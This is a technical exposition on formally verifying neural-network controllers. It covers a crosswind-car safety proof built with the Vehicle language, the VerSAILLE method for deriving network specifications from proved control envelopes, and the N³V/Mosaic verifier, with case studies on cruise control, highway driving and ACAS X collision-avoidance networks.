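The invariant *J* consists of this condition together with |*p*| < 3 and |*s* − *p*| ≤ 0.25. Looking one cycle ahead is enough because the model lets the controller change the velocity by any amount. A car with limited steering would need a stricter invariant, just as the braking car did.

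*J* places no limit on the wind or the velocity separately. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), which first put a neural network into this problem, lets both grow arbitrarily large. Wind that rises by 1 in every cycle eventually exceeds any fixed bound, so no invariant that starts from still air could bound the wind. Only the sum stays small, and an analysis that encloses the states in boxes, with a separate interval for each variable, cannot express this.

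The next step is to find which corrections preserve *J*. If the controller adds *u* to the velocity, the sum becomes *p′* + *v* + *u* + *w′*. The car has just moved by *v* + *w′*, which therefore equals *p′* − *p*, so

new sum = 2*p′* − *p* + *u*

With a perfect sensor, the controller could choose *u* = *p* − 2*p′* and make the new sum zero. The car would then reach the centre line in the next cycle if the wind held steady. The controller never measures the wind, but it needs only two successive positions to calculate this *u*.

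The real controller has only the readings *s′* = *p′* + *e′* and *s* = *p* + *e*, where *e′* and *e* are the sensor errors. In terms of the readings,

new sum = (*u* + 2*s′* − *s*) − 2*e′* + *e*

The new error counts twice and contributes at most 0.50, and the old one contributes at most 0.25. That leaves 1.25 of the available 2 for the expression in brackets. The specification ψ is therefore

|*N*(*s′*, *s*) + 2*s′* − *s*| < 1.25 whenever |*s′*| ≤ 3.25 and |*s*| ≤ 3.25

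The range of readings comes from the road's half-width plus the largest sensor error. With this ψ, the induction from the opening example still works. The new sum is again less than 0.25 + 0.50 + 1.25 = 2, so |*p*| < 3 after every cycle.

The table below follows a car under nearly the worst conditions that the assumptions allow. The wind rises by 1 in every cycle, the sensor alternates between reading 0.25 too high and 0.25 too low, and the network always returns *s* − 2*s′* + 1.2, which is close to the limit ψ allows.

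| Cycle | Wind | Position | Reading | Corrections that ψ allows | Correction | Velocity | *p* + *v* + *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | −3.75 to −1.25 | −1.30 | −1.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.70 | 1.45 | −2.90 to −0.40 | −0.45 | −1.75 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.95 | 3.20 | −6.20 to −3.70 | −3.75 | −5.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.20 | −0.45 to 2.05 | 2.00 | −3.50 | 1.95 |

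From here on, the position alternates between 2.95 and 1.45 while the wind keeps growing.

The derivation agrees with the 2022 paper, which proves the theorem in the theorem prover Agda by induction on the system's state at each time step, and reports that the inductive step requires the controller to satisfy this inequality over this range of readings. An older proof gives an independent check on the invariant. The problem comes from *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990), which had a hand-written controller, whole-number quantities and no sensor error. Imandra, a company that makes a theorem prover of the same name, has reproduced that proof. The proof's invariant lists 13 permitted combinations of *p* and *v* + *w*, such as a position of −1 with a combined speed of 3. In all 13, *p* + *v* + *w* lies between −2 and 2.

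### How much the specification leaves to learning

ψ confines the network to a band 2.5 units wide around the control law *s* − 2*s′*. People worked out that law. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial chapter, introduces the specification with the words "After analysing the system, it turns out". The law is already a complete safe controller, and two ReLU neurons can compute it exactly, one for the positive values and one for the negative. The network in the 2022 paper has more than 20,000 nodes, which its authors call "complete overkill" for so easy a problem. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what learning can discover. People supplied the strategy, and a verifier confirmed that the network stays close to it.

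The network can choose any correction within the band. When both readings are 3, the car is holding steady at the edge of the road, and the correction must lie between −4.25 and −1.75. Near the centre line, the network can leave the steering uncorrected, because a correction of zero satisfies ψ whenever |2*s′* − *s*| < 1.25. This condition holds for about a fifth of all pairs of readings in the range. A learned controller could use this freedom to steer more smoothly or save energy.

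The same derivation gives the width of the band for other roads and sensors. If the road extends *R* on each side, the wind shifts by at most *G* and the sensor error is at most *E*, the network may deviate from the law by up to *R* − *G* − 3*E*. Here that is 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25. Doubling the sensor error to 0.5 would reduce the allowed deviation to 0.5, and an error of two thirds would reduce it to zero. Lowering the maximum sensor error therefore increases the allowed deviation by three times as much.

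The original controller would fail ψ. From a position of −1 and a combined speed of 3, a shift of 1 moves the car to position 3 and raises the combined speed to 4. The only entry in Imandra's list with position 3 has a combined speed of −1, so the controller must have applied a correction of −5. The law gives −7, so the controller deviates from it by 2. That deviation is safe in the original model because the sensor is perfect and the controller can use the whole margin, but it is too large for a car with a noisy sensor.

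For this *J*, the direct form of the obligation allows hardly any more freedom. As long as both readings are less than 2.75 from the centre line, every combination of sensor errors is possible, and the direct condition reduces to the same band. It is slightly looser near the edges, where some errors would imply that the car had already left the road. A larger invariant wouldn't help either, because a single gust can push the car off the road from any state with |*p* + *v* + *w*| > 2.

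A smaller invariant gives another specification that proves the same theorem. If the network stays within 0.25 of the law for readings within 2.25, the car stays within 2 of the centre line and larger readings never occur. The network's outputs for those larger readings therefore don't affect safety. This specification is stricter in the middle of the road but places no requirement on the network for readings beyond 2.25, so a network that fails one specification may satisfy the other.

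Boyer, Green and Moore also proved that once the wind has held steady for four cycles, the car returns to the centre line and stays there until the wind changes. ψ does not guarantee this, because in steady wind and with a perfect sensor, a network that always adds 1.2 to the law's output holds the car 1.2 units off centre indefinitely. Proving this property for a network would require a specification that rules out such a constant bias.

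A second paper, *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), describes the car as a "toy scenario". A realistic controller would have other goals, such as passing through waypoints or avoiding obstacles. The safety theorem could stay the same, but the network would have more inputs, and ψ would have to hold for every value they could take. The paper describes the general challenge as building systems whose safety-critical properties people can verify while the network remains free to pursue its other goals. The car fits this plan because one short inequality describes a safe action. A controller that steers from camera images has no comparable inequality, since nobody can state in terms of pixels which images show a car near the edge of the road. *Vehicle* acknowledges that, for this reason, its method does not readily apply to computer vision.

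### One specification for several tools

The compositional proof needs a network verifier for one half and a theorem prover for the other, and engineers also want to use ψ when they train the network. These tools have different input languages, so people who write ψ separately for each must rely on their own judgement that the versions agree. Daggitt and colleagues developed Vehicle, a small programming language, so that users could write the specification once and have a compiler translate it for all three purposes. In about a dozen lines, the car's specification declares the controller as a function from two numbers to one, then states the range of readings and the inequality.

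The translation for the verifier is harder than it looks, because networks learn best from rescaled inputs. The car's software converts each reading from metres to a number between 0 and 1 by computing (*s* + 4)/8. Engineers understand the specification in metres, but the verifier works on the network's own inputs, and the 2025 paper calls the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the two the *embedding gap*. Vehicle produces two queries for the verifier Marabou, each describing one way to violate ψ. The first looks for inputs *x*₀ and *x*₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 that give an output *y* with

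16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ + *y* ≤ 2.75

In the second query, Marabou searches for a case where the same expression is at least 5.25. The bounds in the two queries are the original limits of −1.25 and 1.25, raised by 4 to account for the rescaling. If Marabou proves that neither query has a solution, the network satisfies ψ. The 2022 paper uses Marabou because each inequality contains both inputs and outputs, and verifiers that only map regions of inputs to regions of outputs could not handle such inequalities.

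For training, Vehicle turns ψ into a *loss function*, a number that measures how badly the network violates the specification. Training tries to reduce this number, which makes the network more likely to pass. Daggitt and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee the network will pass, so Marabou must still check the trained network.

The last translation takes the specification, but not the network, into a theorem prover. The largest networks verified entirely within such a prover have a few hundred neurons, and the machine-learning library PyTorch has about 3,500 operations that a prover would have to represent. Vehicle instead declares the controller as an unknown function and adds ψ as an assumption about it. The prover accepts ψ on trust because, as *Vancomycert* (2026) notes, Vehicle does not yet produce certificates that the prover could check.

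The network is in a separate file, so someone could retrain it after the proof, and the theorem would then describe the old controller. To prevent this, Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with the verifier's result. Whenever Agda checks the proof, it calls Vehicle to compare the file's current hash with the stored one, and the proof fails if the file has changed. This check is quick, whereas rerunning Marabou could interrupt work on the proof for hours.

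Early versions of Vehicle exported only to Agda. The 2026 paper adds three provers and proves the crosswind theorem in all four. The table gives the number of lines of code each prover required. Tensors are the arrays of numbers that networks take as input and return as output.

| Theorem prover | Tensor library | Other code in the prover | Code in the Vehicle compiler | Detects a changed network |
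|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | 192 | 204 | 772 | yes |
| Rocq | 939 | 219 | 720 | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | 783 (already existed) | 178 | 981 | no |
| Imandra | 1,055 | 684 | 862 | no |

All four provers share Vehicle's links to training and verification tools, which take up about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python. In a June talk, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) estimated that adding another prover would take about 800 lines in the compiler and 200 in the prover. The table supports this estimate for provers that already have tensors, but for those that don't, the tensor library can be the largest part of the work.

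The choice of prover matters more for the plant than for the network. The model of the car needs only addition, multiplication and inequalities. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle represents them as rational numbers in Agda, which is sound as long as the network contains no functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. A plant with continuous dynamics needs calculus, so the team used Rocq, which has a much larger mathematical library, for a drug-dosing controller.

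Every translation could also change the meaning of the specification. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it low because the language is so small. They also prove that translation into an intermediate language common to all the provers preserves meaning, assuming that components such as the type-checker are correct. The proof does not cover the last step, which writes the result out as text for each prover.

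The Rocq file printed in the paper appears to contain an error of this kind. The Agda and Imandra files rescale a reading *s* as (*s* + 4)/8, but the Rocq file omits the brackets, so under the usual order of operations it computes *s* + 4/8. A safety proof built on that file would apply to a car whose network receives *s* + 0.5, while Marabou's result applies to a network that receives (*s* + 4)/8. Rocq could not detect the difference, because the exported assumption is its only information about the network.

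## From a proved control envelope to a condition on the network

The network specification for the crosswind car was worked out by hand. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that derives such specifications automatically from control envelopes already proved safe.

An envelope is designed to leave choices open. *CESAR* (2023), a paper on computing envelopes, gives each action an *action guard*, a formula describing the states in which the action is safe. The braking car's test before *a* := 2 was an action guard.

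VerSAILLE has four steps:

1. Start from an envelope *ctrl* with a proof of *Γ* → [(*ctrl*; *plant*)\*]*P* and its loop invariant *J*.
2. Derive a formula *C*(*x*, *u*) that is true only if the envelope allows action *u* in state *x*.
3. Ask a network verifier whether any state in *J* makes *C*(*x*, *N*(*x*)) false.
4. If there is no such state, the network inherits the envelope's proof for any number of cycles.

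The network specification ψ is therefore that *J*(*x*) → *C*(*x*, *N*(*x*)) holds for every state *x*. It contains no differential equations because the envelope's proof already covers the motion.

### Deriving the allowed-action formula

The second step uses ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed to check machines while they run. Their example is a tank that holds at most *m* litres and currently contains *x*. At least once every *T* seconds, the controller chooses a flow *f* in litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. A prime again marks a rate of change, and a plus sign marks a new value.

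*ctrl* = *f* := \*; ?(−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*T*)

*plant* = *t* := 0; {*x*′ = *f*, *t*′ = 1 & *x* ≥ 0 and *t* ≤ *T*}

The invariant is 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m*. The envelope preserves it because the chosen flow can add at most *m* − *x* litres before the next decision.

Suppose that a different controller sets the flow to *f*⁺. The envelope allows this if at least one run of *ctrl* ends with the same flow, which the logic expresses as ⟨*ctrl*⟩ *f* = *f*⁺. ModelPlex then uses the logic's axioms to eliminate the program from the formula. A choice between programs becomes "or", a test becomes "and", and an arbitrary assignment becomes "there is a value such that". For the tank, this gives

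there is an *f* such that −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*T* and *f* = *f*⁺

which simplifies to −1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*T*. The theorem prover KeYmaera X carries out the derivation and proves each step. The result may be stricter than the envelope, but never looser.

Checking the invariant alone is not enough. When a 10-litre tank contains 9.8 litres, the invariant holds at the moment of decision whatever flow the controller chooses, but at 1 litre per second the tank overflows after 0.2 seconds. If the controller decides once per second, the allowed-action formula limits the flow to 0.2 litres per second.

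ModelPlex was designed for use during operation. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains, nobody can prove the formula in advance because the new values are still unknown, so the system completes the proof at run time by filling in measurements. VerSAILLE fills in the network's output instead:

0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m* → −1 ≤ *N*(*x*) ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*T*

A verifier can now settle the question for all water levels before anyone connects the network to a tank.

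### The network as a program inside the logic

To state what the network inherits, Teuber and colleagues need a hybrid program that behaves exactly as the network does. They first describe the network by a formula *κ*(*x*, *u*) that is true exactly when *u* = *N*(*x*). For a ReLU neuron with weighted total *z* and output *y*, the formula contains the condition "*z* ≥ 0 and *y* = *z*, or *z* < 0 and *y* = 0". Similar conditions describe the other neurons, and "there are values such that" covers all the intermediate quantities. The program is then

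*mirror* = *u*⁺ := \*; ?*κ*(*x*, *u*⁺); *u* := *u*⁺

The program picks an arbitrary number and discards the run unless that number is the network's output. Teuber and colleagues call it a *nondeterministic mirror*, although only one choice passes the test. Its purpose is to give the safety claim an exact meaning in the logic, and nobody has to run it or reason about it neuron by neuron.

The soundness theorem assumes that *Γ* → [(*ctrl*; *plant*)\*]*P* is true, that *J* is an invariant of this loop and that *C* is a correct allowed-action formula for *ctrl*. If a sound verifier then reports that no state satisfies both *J*(*x*) and ¬*C*(*x*, *N*(*x*)), with ¬ for "not", it follows that

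*Γ* → [(*mirror*; *plant*)\*]*P*

If the network never chooses a forbidden action in a state that satisfies the invariant, the system stays safe when the network replaces the envelope, however many times the loop repeats.

The proof is by induction, as for the loop rule. From any state in *J*, the network's action satisfies *C*, so some run of *ctrl* chooses the same action. The plant can then move in the same ways in both systems, so the pass ends in *J* again. Every run of the network's loop is therefore also a run of the envelope's loop, a relationship logicians call *refinement*.

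The theorem covers feed-forward networks with most common activation functions, the functions that neurons apply to their weighted totals. It requires these functions to be piecewise *Noetherian*. A Noetherian function belongs to a finite family of functions whose derivatives are all polynomials in the input and the family's members. The sigmoid *σ* qualifies because its derivative is *σ*(1 − *σ*).

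| Class of network | Examples of functions | Is the condition decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | yes |
| Piecewise linear | leaky ReLU, max pooling | yes |
| Piecewise polynomial | squares | yes |
| Piecewise Noetherian | sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent, GELU, softmax | no general guarantee |

Each class includes the ones above it. The decidability results apply when *J* and *C* are polynomial formulas. They don't conflict with Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem, because a network that fails the condition may still be safe.

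### Adaptive cruise control

Teuber and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Let *p* be the gap between them, *v* its rate of change and *a* the rate of change of *v*. The gap shrinks when *v* is negative, and braking makes *a* positive. In the paper, the model and the conditions use opposite signs for *a*, and the invariant includes states from which the gap reaches exactly zero under full braking. The version below uses one sign throughout and excludes those states.

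The invariant is the braking car's stopping-distance condition, with distance and speed measured relative to the car in front:

*J*: *p* > 0 and 2*Bp* > *v*²

The envelope always allows full braking, *a* = *B*. It allows any other *a* within the car's limits if the car would still satisfy *J* after holding that value for *T* seconds:

2*B*(*p* + *Tv* + *aT*²/2) > (*v* + *aT*)²

This inequality applies only to the end of the period. If the gap shrinks and then grows before the next decision, the envelope also requires *v*² < 2*ap*, so that the gap is still positive when it is smallest.

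The network specification therefore requires that, for every *p* and *v* in *J*, the output *N*(*p*, *v*) either equals *B* or meets these conditions. Unlike the crosswind car's specification, this one contains squares and products. Most network verifiers do not accept these, so Teuber and colleagues built their own tool, N³V.

In their experiments, *a* could range from −100 to 100, and *T* was 0.1. The table gives the values of *a* that the formula allows when the gap is closing at a speed of 25.

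| Gap | Allowed values of *a* |
|---|---|
| 3.2 | above 96.3 |
| 4 | above 60.2 |
| 5 | above 21.6 |
| 6 | above −12.2 |
| 10 | any |

At gaps of 3.125 or less, the car is outside *J* and even full braking comes too late.

Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 neurons to control the car. N³V found that the network produced forbidden actions for about 3 percent of its inputs. They then retrained it, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, it failed only at gaps below 0.08 with *v* between −2 and 0.1.

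They propose a backup controller that brakes in this remaining region. The guarantee for trips of any length depends on that backup, because the theorem requires the condition on all of *J* and a trip could enter the region. The guarantee also depends on the range of inputs that N³V examined, which included gaps only up to 100. The proof adds a test to the plant that discards any run in which the gap grows larger, so it does not cover a car that falls farther behind and then catches up too fast.

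### What a counterexample means

A counterexample is a state in *J* where the network chooses an action that the formula forbids. It blocks the proof, but it doesn't show that the system will ever crash.

An action that the cruise-control formula forbids may be dangerous. If the action is within the car's limits, the formula forbids it only if it could make a crash unavoidable. When the car holds such an action for the full *T* seconds, either the gap closes during that time or full braking afterward comes too late. One of N³V's counterexample regions for the cruise-control network lay around a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, and a simulated car that passed through it crashed.

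Even so, the car may never reach that state. If a network always keeps a gap of at least 50, its mistakes at a gap of 5 are harmless, but proving this requires a narrower envelope with a smaller invariant.

An envelope can also be stricter than safety requires. The braking car's envelope contained only two actions, braking at 5 m/s² and accelerating at 2 m/s². A network that coasts at 10 m/s with 22 metres to go would violate the resulting formula, although coasting for a second and then braking to a stop takes only 20 metres. Adding coasting to the envelope, with its own guard, would remove this counterexample.

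Simulation from the counterexample state can help to distinguish these cases. A crash that braking would have avoided shows that the network's choices are dangerous from that state, but not that the system reaches it in normal use. A run without a crash shows little, since the danger may depend on what the environment does next. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind, and it completed a test of 30,000 time steps without crashing. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions led to trouble only under particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produced.

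### A highway car in 2025

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, April 2025) applies the method to a highway-driving challenge set for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. The model has two cars in a single lane. Unlike the car in front in the cruise-control example, the other car may brake or accelerate at any moment. The controlled car reacts at least once every *T* seconds, and its brakes may be weaker at some times than others.

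When the controlled car is behind, the proof compares the places where the two cars would stop. Let *x* and *v* be its position and speed, and *y* and *w* those of the car in front. *L* is the length of each car, *b* the braking that the controlled car can always achieve and *B* the strongest braking possible. The invariant that matters for the network is

*x* + *L* ≤ *y* and *x* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *L* < *y* + *w*²/(2*B*)

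with both speeds between zero and the speed limit. It assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as possible and the controlled car only as hard as it can guarantee. To coast or accelerate at a rate *a*, the controlled car needs an additional distance of (*a*/*b* + 1)(*aT*²/2 + *Tv*), the same expression as for the braking car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with *b* = 4 m/s², *B* = 5 m/s², *L* = 5 m and *T* = 1 s. Their positions must differ by more than 27.5 metres for the controlled car to be safe if it brakes now, by more than 57.5 metres if it coasts, and by more than about 101 metres if it accelerates at 5 m/s².

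Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the envelope prevents collisions over any length of trip. They separately proved the same for the case where the controlled car drives ahead of the other, but checked the networks only for the case where it drives behind. Their networks output three numbers, and the car brakes, coasts or accelerates depending on which is largest, so they added this selection to the envelope and proved that the extended version refines the original. They also simplified the resulting condition on the network and proved that the simpler form is equivalent under stated assumptions about the surrounding software.

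The challenge came with trained networks, but their actions did not match its written description. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s could "brake" by lowering the target to 15 m/s and still speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained two networks of their own, neither of which satisfied the condition.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic during training | simulator's default | frequent emergency braking |
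| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crashes occurred in simulated runs that began in the counterexample regions. Braking would have prevented all 538 of the first network's crashes in default traffic, so these were real errors by the network. Prebet and colleagues attribute them partly to the simulator, in which front cars rarely brake hard. In a separate test, the front car braked hard and the controlled car had only its guaranteed braking. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. All of these runs started in states from which the envelope can keep the car safe, and a run-time check based on the same formula prevented every crash.

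For the second network, they started most training runs inside the invariant and gave other cars a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. The trained network then completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. Those runs established little about the remaining states, as the verifier's 11,059 regions show.

In 221 of the second network's crash cases, the simulated car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which seemed to contradict the theorem. Prebet and colleagues traced this to the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

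The study thus produced a proved envelope and a usable test, but no verified network. Teuber and colleagues had already said that the main obstacle to further case studies was the shortage of networks that are safe over unbounded time.

### What the method takes as given

VerSAILLE starts from a model of the plant. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that a safety proof applies to a real machine only as far as the model adequately describes that machine. The cruise-control proof, for example, assumes that the front car never changes speed, so it does not apply when that car brakes. The highway model removes this assumption but adds others about traffic farther ahead. Its network receives data on up to five cars, and the verification assumes that each car beyond the first two is faster than the one behind it.

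The method also needs an envelope, its proof and an invariant *J*. Teuber and colleagues take these from earlier work in control theory, develop them in KeYmaera X or obtain them from a synthesis tool such as CESAR. VerSAILLE derives the network specification from them but does not search for *J*. The envelope must read and set the same quantities as the network, or someone must model the software that converts between the two sets of quantities.

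Finally, the theorem treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, but hardware rounds. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that some safe envelopes don't tolerate even tiny errors. In its example, a robot can move only toward a wall. When it touches the wall, its only safe velocity is exactly zero, and any error in the wrong direction causes a collision. Allowing the robot to back away solves this, but making it stop earlier doesn't, because repeated small errors can still carry it to the wall.

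They found that the cruise-control envelope has the same weakness. As the gap approaches 3.125 at a closing speed of 25, the range of allowed values for *a* narrows toward the single value 100, so any fixed error in the braking eventually exceeds the margin. They changed the envelope and extended the network condition to require safety for every error up to a chosen bound. A separate tool then generates an implementation whose rounding errors stay within that bound.

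## Checking the condition on the network

A network meets the specification VerSAILLE produces if the invariant *J* contains no state *x* where the network's action *N*(*x*) violates the allowed-action formula *C*. The soundness theorem then extends the envelope's safety proof to the network. Teuber and colleagues check this condition for ReLU networks with an algorithm called Mosaic, which their tool N³V implements.

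### Why the query is hard

Most work on network verification concerns a small region around a single input, such as all slightly altered versions of one photograph. In a region that small, most neurons are either always active or always inactive, so the verifier has few linear pieces to examine. *J* is much larger. For cruise control, it contains every combination of gap and speed from which the car can still avoid a collision, and many more neurons switch on or off within it.

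Shrinking *J* to make the problem easier can hide important failures. Teuber and colleagues tried to use NNV, a bounded-reachability tool, to prove that the cruise-control network never takes the car out of *J*. NNV accepts only linear constraints, so they replaced *J* with a smaller region with straight edges. With some settings, the check passed a network that N³V had already shown to be unsafe. The smaller region left out the states near the edge of *J*, where the car most urgently needs to brake.

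Physics also makes the query nonlinear, which is why the cruise-control formula contains squares and products. Network verifiers typically track flat-sided regions through the layers of a network, and these regions cannot exactly represent a curved boundary. Verifiers also require a query in a fixed form, with one list of conditions on the input and a set of alternatives for the output, whereas *C* can combine "and" and "or" in any way.

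General-purpose solvers accept such formulas but handle the network poorly. Teuber and colleagues ran six of them on the cruise-control query for a network with four layers of 64 neurons. Three produced no answer in 12 hours, one ran out of memory, and two stopped without an answer within 43 minutes. N³V found counterexamples in 87 seconds and took 124 seconds to verify the retrained network outside the small region that needs a backup controller.

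### How Mosaic works

Mosaic begins by bounding each nonlinear term with linear pieces. In the cruise-control experiments, where full braking is 100, *J* requires the gap to exceed *v*²/200. A crude approximation for closing speeds up to 100 uses two pieces:

| Closing speed | Certainly outside *J* | Undecided | Certainly inside *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | no positive gap | gap up to 12.5 | gap above 12.5 |
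| 50 to 100 | gap up to 12.5 | gap from 12.5 to 50 | gap above 50 |

N³V can use sloping lines, which leave a narrower undecided band. It adds the linear conditions to the formula and keeps the original polynomials. These conditions are true throughout the chosen range, so the formula's solutions don't change.

The next step divides the input space into flat-sided tiles. A SAT solver, which handles only "and", "or" and "not", treats each inequality as a variable that is either true or false and looks for settings that satisfy the formula. N³V takes the linear inequalities about the inputs from one such setting, which define a tile, and then collects all the unsafe outputs for that tile into a single query. The SMT solver Z3 discards settings that are arithmetically impossible, such as a gap both above 12.5 and below 5. The tiles never overlap, so the verifier does not check the same inputs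 twice.

N³V then drops the polynomial conditions and passes each tile to nnenum, an existing verifier for linear queries. Dropping conditions can only enlarge the search, so if nnenum finds no counterexample in any tile, the network satisfies the specification. To search a tile, nnenum follows it through the network layer by layer and splits it wherever a neuron could be either active or inactive. On each resulting piece the network is *affine*, meaning its output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

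Some of the counterexamples nnenum returns are false alarms. For example, at a closing speed of 40, a gap of 5 is outside *J*, because the car needs a gap of more than 8, but it lies in the undecided band. N³V therefore uses Z3 to check whether the piece contains any point that violates the original, nonlinear specification. Because the network is affine there, its output in the cruise-control example is *αp* + *βv* + *γ* for known numbers *α*, *β* and *γ*. Substituting this expression leaves a few polynomial inequalities in *p* and *v*, however many neurons the network has.

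Teuber and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks and polynomial specifications over bounded ranges, meaning that it reports a violation exactly when there is one. The linear bounds affect its speed but not its answer.

The cost can still be enormous. For *m* inequalities, *n* neurons and *i* inputs, the worst-case running time grows as

2^(*m* + *n* + 2^*i*)

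There may be 2^*m* queries, each with up to 2^*n* affine pieces, and the exact method for polynomials takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Giving that method the whole network would take time on the order of 2^(*m* + 2^(*n* + *i*)). With *n* = 270 neurons and *i* = 3 inputs, the inner power is 2³ = 8 for Mosaic and 2²⁷³ for the direct approach. Queries usually have far fewer than 2^*n* pieces.

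The tiling step matters most for specifications with many alternatives. The table compares cruise control with two of the aircraft queries described below.

| Query | Combinations that the logic allows | Combinations also possible in arithmetic | Queries for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| Aircraft, "strengthen descent to 2,500" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

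Most of the reduction from 39 trillion to 19,000 comes from checking the arithmetic early, which eliminates nearly all the combinations. Grouping the unsafe outputs by tile reduces the remainder by a factor of about 3.5. The figure of 39 trillion is an upper bound on what a simpler rewriting method might produce, since that method could also simplify the formula along the way.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

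The paper's largest study concerns neural networks developed for ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system. When another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes too close, the system gives the pilot an instruction, or *advisory*, such as "do not climb". The aim is to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers trained the networks to reproduce the system's large decision tables in compact form. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six layers of 45 neurons. The largest of the network's nine outputs determines the next advisory.

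Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and its invariant from *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories...* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017). Roughly, *J* contains the states in which a pilot who follows the current advisory stays clear of the intruder. Following an advisory means accelerating at no less than a set rate, a quarter or a third of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. The network may therefore issue a new advisory only if following it keeps the aircraft clear of the intruder.

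The analysis covered intruders in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the potential collision. The running times are for a laptop processor.

| Previous advisory | Result | Running time | Counterexample regions | First counterexample after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none | |
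| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.5 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.2 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.1 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.9 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.7 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.5 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

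In the unsafe cases, listing every region where the network fails took most of the time. An engineer who only needed to know whether the network passes could have stopped at the first counterexample.

In one of these failures, the aircraft has been climbing under an advisory of at least 1,500 feet per minute when the network switches the advisory to a descent of at least 1,500. Six seconds later, there is a near mid-air collision that a different advisory would have avoided. Such a late reversal is dangerous because the aircraft has little time to descend. In a rough calculation, an aircraft climbing at exactly 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, reverses at a third of gravity. It takes about 4.7 seconds to reach the same speed downward, and by then it is back at the height where it began. After six seconds, it is only about 33 feet below that height. If it had kept climbing, it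 would have been 150 feet above it.

The proof for "do not climb" depended on the exact recheck, because the linear bounds alone left false alarms. An earlier analysis of these networks used hand-made linear approximations, so it could not have proved this case.

The two safe results apply only to intruders in level flight, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for both networks. The results also exclude "clear of conflict", the output that means no action is necessary, because it places no requirement on the pilot that the proof could use. A network that always output "clear of conflict" would therefore pass the check without preventing any collisions. The results establish that the two networks' advisories are safe against intruders in level flight, but not that the networks issue an advisory whenever the pilot needs one.

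### Cruise control and the airship

The cruise-control queries took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how closely the linear pieces followed the curves.

| Linear bounds on the curves | Two layers of 64 neurons | Four layers of 64 | Four layers of 64, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s |
| coarse | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s |
| finer | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s |
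| finest | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s |

Coarse bounds helped in every case. For the larger network before retraining, they cut the false alarms Z3 had to reject from 5,658 to 1,889. Finer bounds sometimes made the analysis slower, perhaps because they divide the input space into more tiles.

Teuber and colleagues also tried four bounded-reachability tools from a 2022 competition on a region covering 0.009 percent of the states that N³V had examined. Only NNV reached a result, taking 711 seconds to show that the car is safe for a tenth of a second. Such tools have since improved, but they still have to follow the car's motion, which Mosaic avoids.

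The airship network, trained for 1.4 million steps, passed its test flight even though many of its actions were potentially unsafe, because random wind rarely produces the gusts that expose them. For example, if a crash required ten gusts in a row from the most extreme tenth of the range, the chance of a given series of ten gusts causing one would be one in ten billion. To be safe in the worst case, the network must respond well to those gusts too.

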